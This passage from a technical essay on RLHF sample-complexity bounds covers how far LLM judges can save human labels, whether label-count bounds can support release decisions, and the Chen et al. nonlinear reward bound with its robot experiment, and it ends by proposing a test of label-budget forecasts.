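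This bound is precise enough to rule out a plan to replace 90 percent of the human scores with those of such a judge. It doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge can agree with people often and still be useless. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers are good, and the judge approves a random 90 percent of them. It agrees with people 82 percent of the time and has no average bias, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs, so it saves no labels.

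In experiments with good-or-bad scores on a knowledge test and a chat test, the limit on a judge's savings stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model can save more, up to a theoretical factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

The formula has no unstated constants, and a developer can estimate ρ from a pilot. If half the outputs are good and 200 doubly scored outputs give a correlation of 0.7, that estimate could be off by about 0.1, which puts the limit on the saving between a factor of 1.6 and 2.8. This range is narrow enough to decide how many people to hire for a test. The formula doesn't apply to training a reward model, where Xu and colleagues saved far more human labels by choosing which AI labels to check.

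### Whether the evidence supports release

A release decision needs an upper limit on the failure rate in actual use. If the laboratory tolerates failures in 1 percent of cases, limits of 0.9 percent and 0.01 percent both support release, while a limit of 1.1 percent does not. The 3/n rule gives such a limit from random tests. Collecting as many training labels as a theorem requires is evidence of safety only if all the theorem's assumptions hold, so the theorem does not provide this limit.

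UK AISI asks whether developers could at least find a lower and an upper limit on the true reward that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. Such limits could be quite far apart. If every catastrophic action has a reward below −100, knowing that an action's reward lies between −20 and 10 is enough to show that it isn't catastrophic. Limits of −101 and −99 are much closer together but don't show whether the action is catastrophic.

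The theory needed for this does not yet exist. UK AISI lists as an open problem how many samples it takes to learn a true reward that depends on hidden facts about the world, even when the data can identify that reward. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for theoretical models of what makes reward modelling hard, including human labelling errors and reward models that generalise badly. UK AISI also asks whether a bound based on file size could limit the remaining probability of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

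These agendas don't show whether any laboratory's safety framework, system card or risk report from 2025 or 2026 relies on a sample complexity bound. A document that relied on one would have to state the error being bounded, the confidence level, the number of labels and the value of every constant, and give evidence that the assumptions hold for the model being released. A count of labels or clean tests would not be enough by itself. A document that claimed such a guarantee for learning what people value would go beyond the theory that UK AISI describes.

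### Replacing unknown constants with measured ones

One response to bounds that nobody can calculate is to rewrite them using quantities measured after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for rewards that may be nonlinear in their d parameters. For each labelled pair, let z be the difference between the gradients of the two rewards at the learned parameters θ̂. Let Σ̂ be the average of zzᵀ, and α̂ its smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the pairs vary in the direction they cover least. With the regularisation term set to zero, the theorem is

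‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ̂ ≤ (a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂)) / (2a₂)

where

a₀ = b₁ · √(8d · ln(2d/δ) / (α̂n))

a₁ = ζ − (d·c₁/α̂) · √(8 · ln(2d²/δ) / n)

a₂ = (8ζb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d) / α̂^(3/2)

Here ζ, called γ earlier, is the smallest slope of the choice curve. The constant b₁ limits the reward's gradient, b₂ limits its matrix of second derivatives, c₁ limits each second derivative, and c₂ limits how fast those derivatives change. The quantity a₀ measures sampling noise and shrinks as 1/√n, while a₂ measures curvature. When the reward is linear, a₂ is zero and the bound becomes a₀/a₁.

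The theorem assumes realizability, with the true parameters within B of the origin. It also requires a positive α̂, a large enough n and a small enough B. Under these conditions, the bound goes to zero as n grows, whereas Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound for nonlinear rewards levels off at a positive constant.

#### What the bound requires

Chen and colleagues describe the bound as computable, but only Σ̂ and α̂ come from the data and the learned parameters. The other constants have to hold for every permitted parameter setting, so the developer must derive them from the network's design or assume them.

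Even if those constants are known exactly, the bound is very loose. The earlier example had 4,096 parameters, a largest reward difference of 2 and an error of 0.1. If the reward is also linear and the pairs cover every direction equally, which makes α̂ as large as possible, the formula requires at least 3.7 trillion comparisons. That is about 100,000 times the 37 million from Zhu and colleagues' bound with C set to 1.

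A companion theorem is more useful for linear rewards. It gives 39 million comparisons for the same example with every constant stated, which largely settles what C should be. The proof omits a factor of one half in a Taylor expansion, but in the linear case another step overestimates the label noise by enough to make up for it. As the robotics experiments showed, 39 million is still far too high to use as a budget.

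For nonlinear rewards, the limit on B is severe. Combining it with the definitions above, and allowing any amount of regularisation, gives

b₂B < b₁ / (4d)

The left-hand side limits how much the gradient can change between the centre of the permitted region and its edge. The change is at most 0.3 percent of the largest gradient allowed with 84 parameters, and at most 0.006 percent with 4,096. The theorem therefore covers nonlinear rewards only in a region where they are almost linear.

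#### Large language models

α̂ can be positive only if there are at least as many comparisons as parameters, because each comparison adds information about only one direction in parameter space. A reward model with 7 billion trainable parameters would need at least 7 billion comparisons.

For an ordinary language model with all its layers trained, the bound guarantees nothing, however many comparisons are collected. The model's attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices, so doubling one matrix in a pair and halving the other leaves every output unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot detect the change, which makes α̂ exactly zero. Chen and colleagues call the bound empty in that case. A developer could avoid the problem by training only the last layer, but the reward would then be linear and the companion theorem would be more useful.

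Chen and colleagues don't report a value of the bound for any experiment. They did test a rule, inspired by the theorem, for choosing pairs that increase the smallest eigenvalue. They trained a reward model with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons from a simulated running robot, then added 50 more.

| Training data | Accuracy on all 10,000 comparisons | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 73.4% | 0.57 |
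| With 50 random additions | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| With 50 chosen additions | 96.4% | 0.99 |

The gain is large, although this is one small task with labels based on a known reward. Even with a linear reward and the steepest possible choice curve, the formula would require 1.8 million comparisons to guarantee an error of 1 in the reward difference. The rule worked well with 150 because it uses only the ranking of pairs by how much they improve coverage, and looseness in the bound doesn't change that ranking.

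### Bounds as guides to algorithm design

A bound can also help in designing a whole training method, by showing what makes a method need so many labels so that the designer can remove the cause. For example, the number of labels needed by the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, rather than exponentially. This is useful to know even if the constant in the bound is far too large for setting a labelling budget.

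*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a similar approach to answers that a model rarely produces. A model that samples only from its current output distribution is unlikely to produce a new, correct proof, so people rarely get to reward one. The paper states this formally in a proposition and uses it to argue for methods that deliberately seek unfamiliar answers.

Experiments give some support for letting theory guide design. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a method developed from theory improved with each round of new labels. After its first round, it achieved a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than direct preference optimization did with a larger offline dataset. A reward model supplied the scores, so the result may not hold with human labellers.

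But theory played only a part in developing the most label-efficient method described here. Asghari and colleagues developed all four of their algorithms by trial and error, and they dropped the methods without a reward model because those weren't competitive. Theory can also mislead designers, as it did with the optimistic algorithms that Li and Yan later proved could get stuck. For a laboratory, the sensible use of a bound is to choose which two or three methods to test.

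### A test of predicted label counts

An experiment could settle whether bounds can also set budgets. Researchers would choose perhaps 50 labelling tasks and fix a target for each, such as winning 60 percent of comparisons against a given model. Before anyone collected the main set of labels, each forecaster would publish a prediction of how many labels each task needed. The researchers would then collect labels for each task in batches until the model being trained reached the target or the money ran out.

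Every forecaster would get the same unlabelled outputs, starting model and pilot of 1,000 labels. Some forecasts would come from bounds, with every constant filled in. Others would come from a learning curve fitted to the pilot, from past budgets, or from a single guess used for every task. A bound that did worse than the fitted curve could still be useful if combining the two gave better forecasts than the curve alone.

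The organisers could score the forecasts by rank correlation and error factor, as Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan did for games. Using more tasks would make a high correlation less likely to arise by chance. With ten tasks, a worthless method has a 5 percent chance of a rank correlation above about 0.56. With 50, that threshold falls to about 0.24. The organisers should also use half the tasks to find one correction factor for each method, then apply it unchanged to the rest. That would show which loose bounds can be corrected by rescaling.

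Tasks that never reach their target should stay in the results, because leaving them out would favour methods that ignore labeller bias. The organisers could also record how much each forecast would have cost a laboratory that followed it, since a threefold error is harmless on some tasks and expensive on others.

At 20,000 labels a task and a dollar a label, 50 tasks would cost $1 million. Using simulated labels for 40 of them would reduce that to about $200,000 plus computing costs, but the ten tasks with human labels would be too few to rank the methods reliably. Repeating the test a year later with new models and the same correction factors would show whether a method's forecasts stay accurate when training changes.
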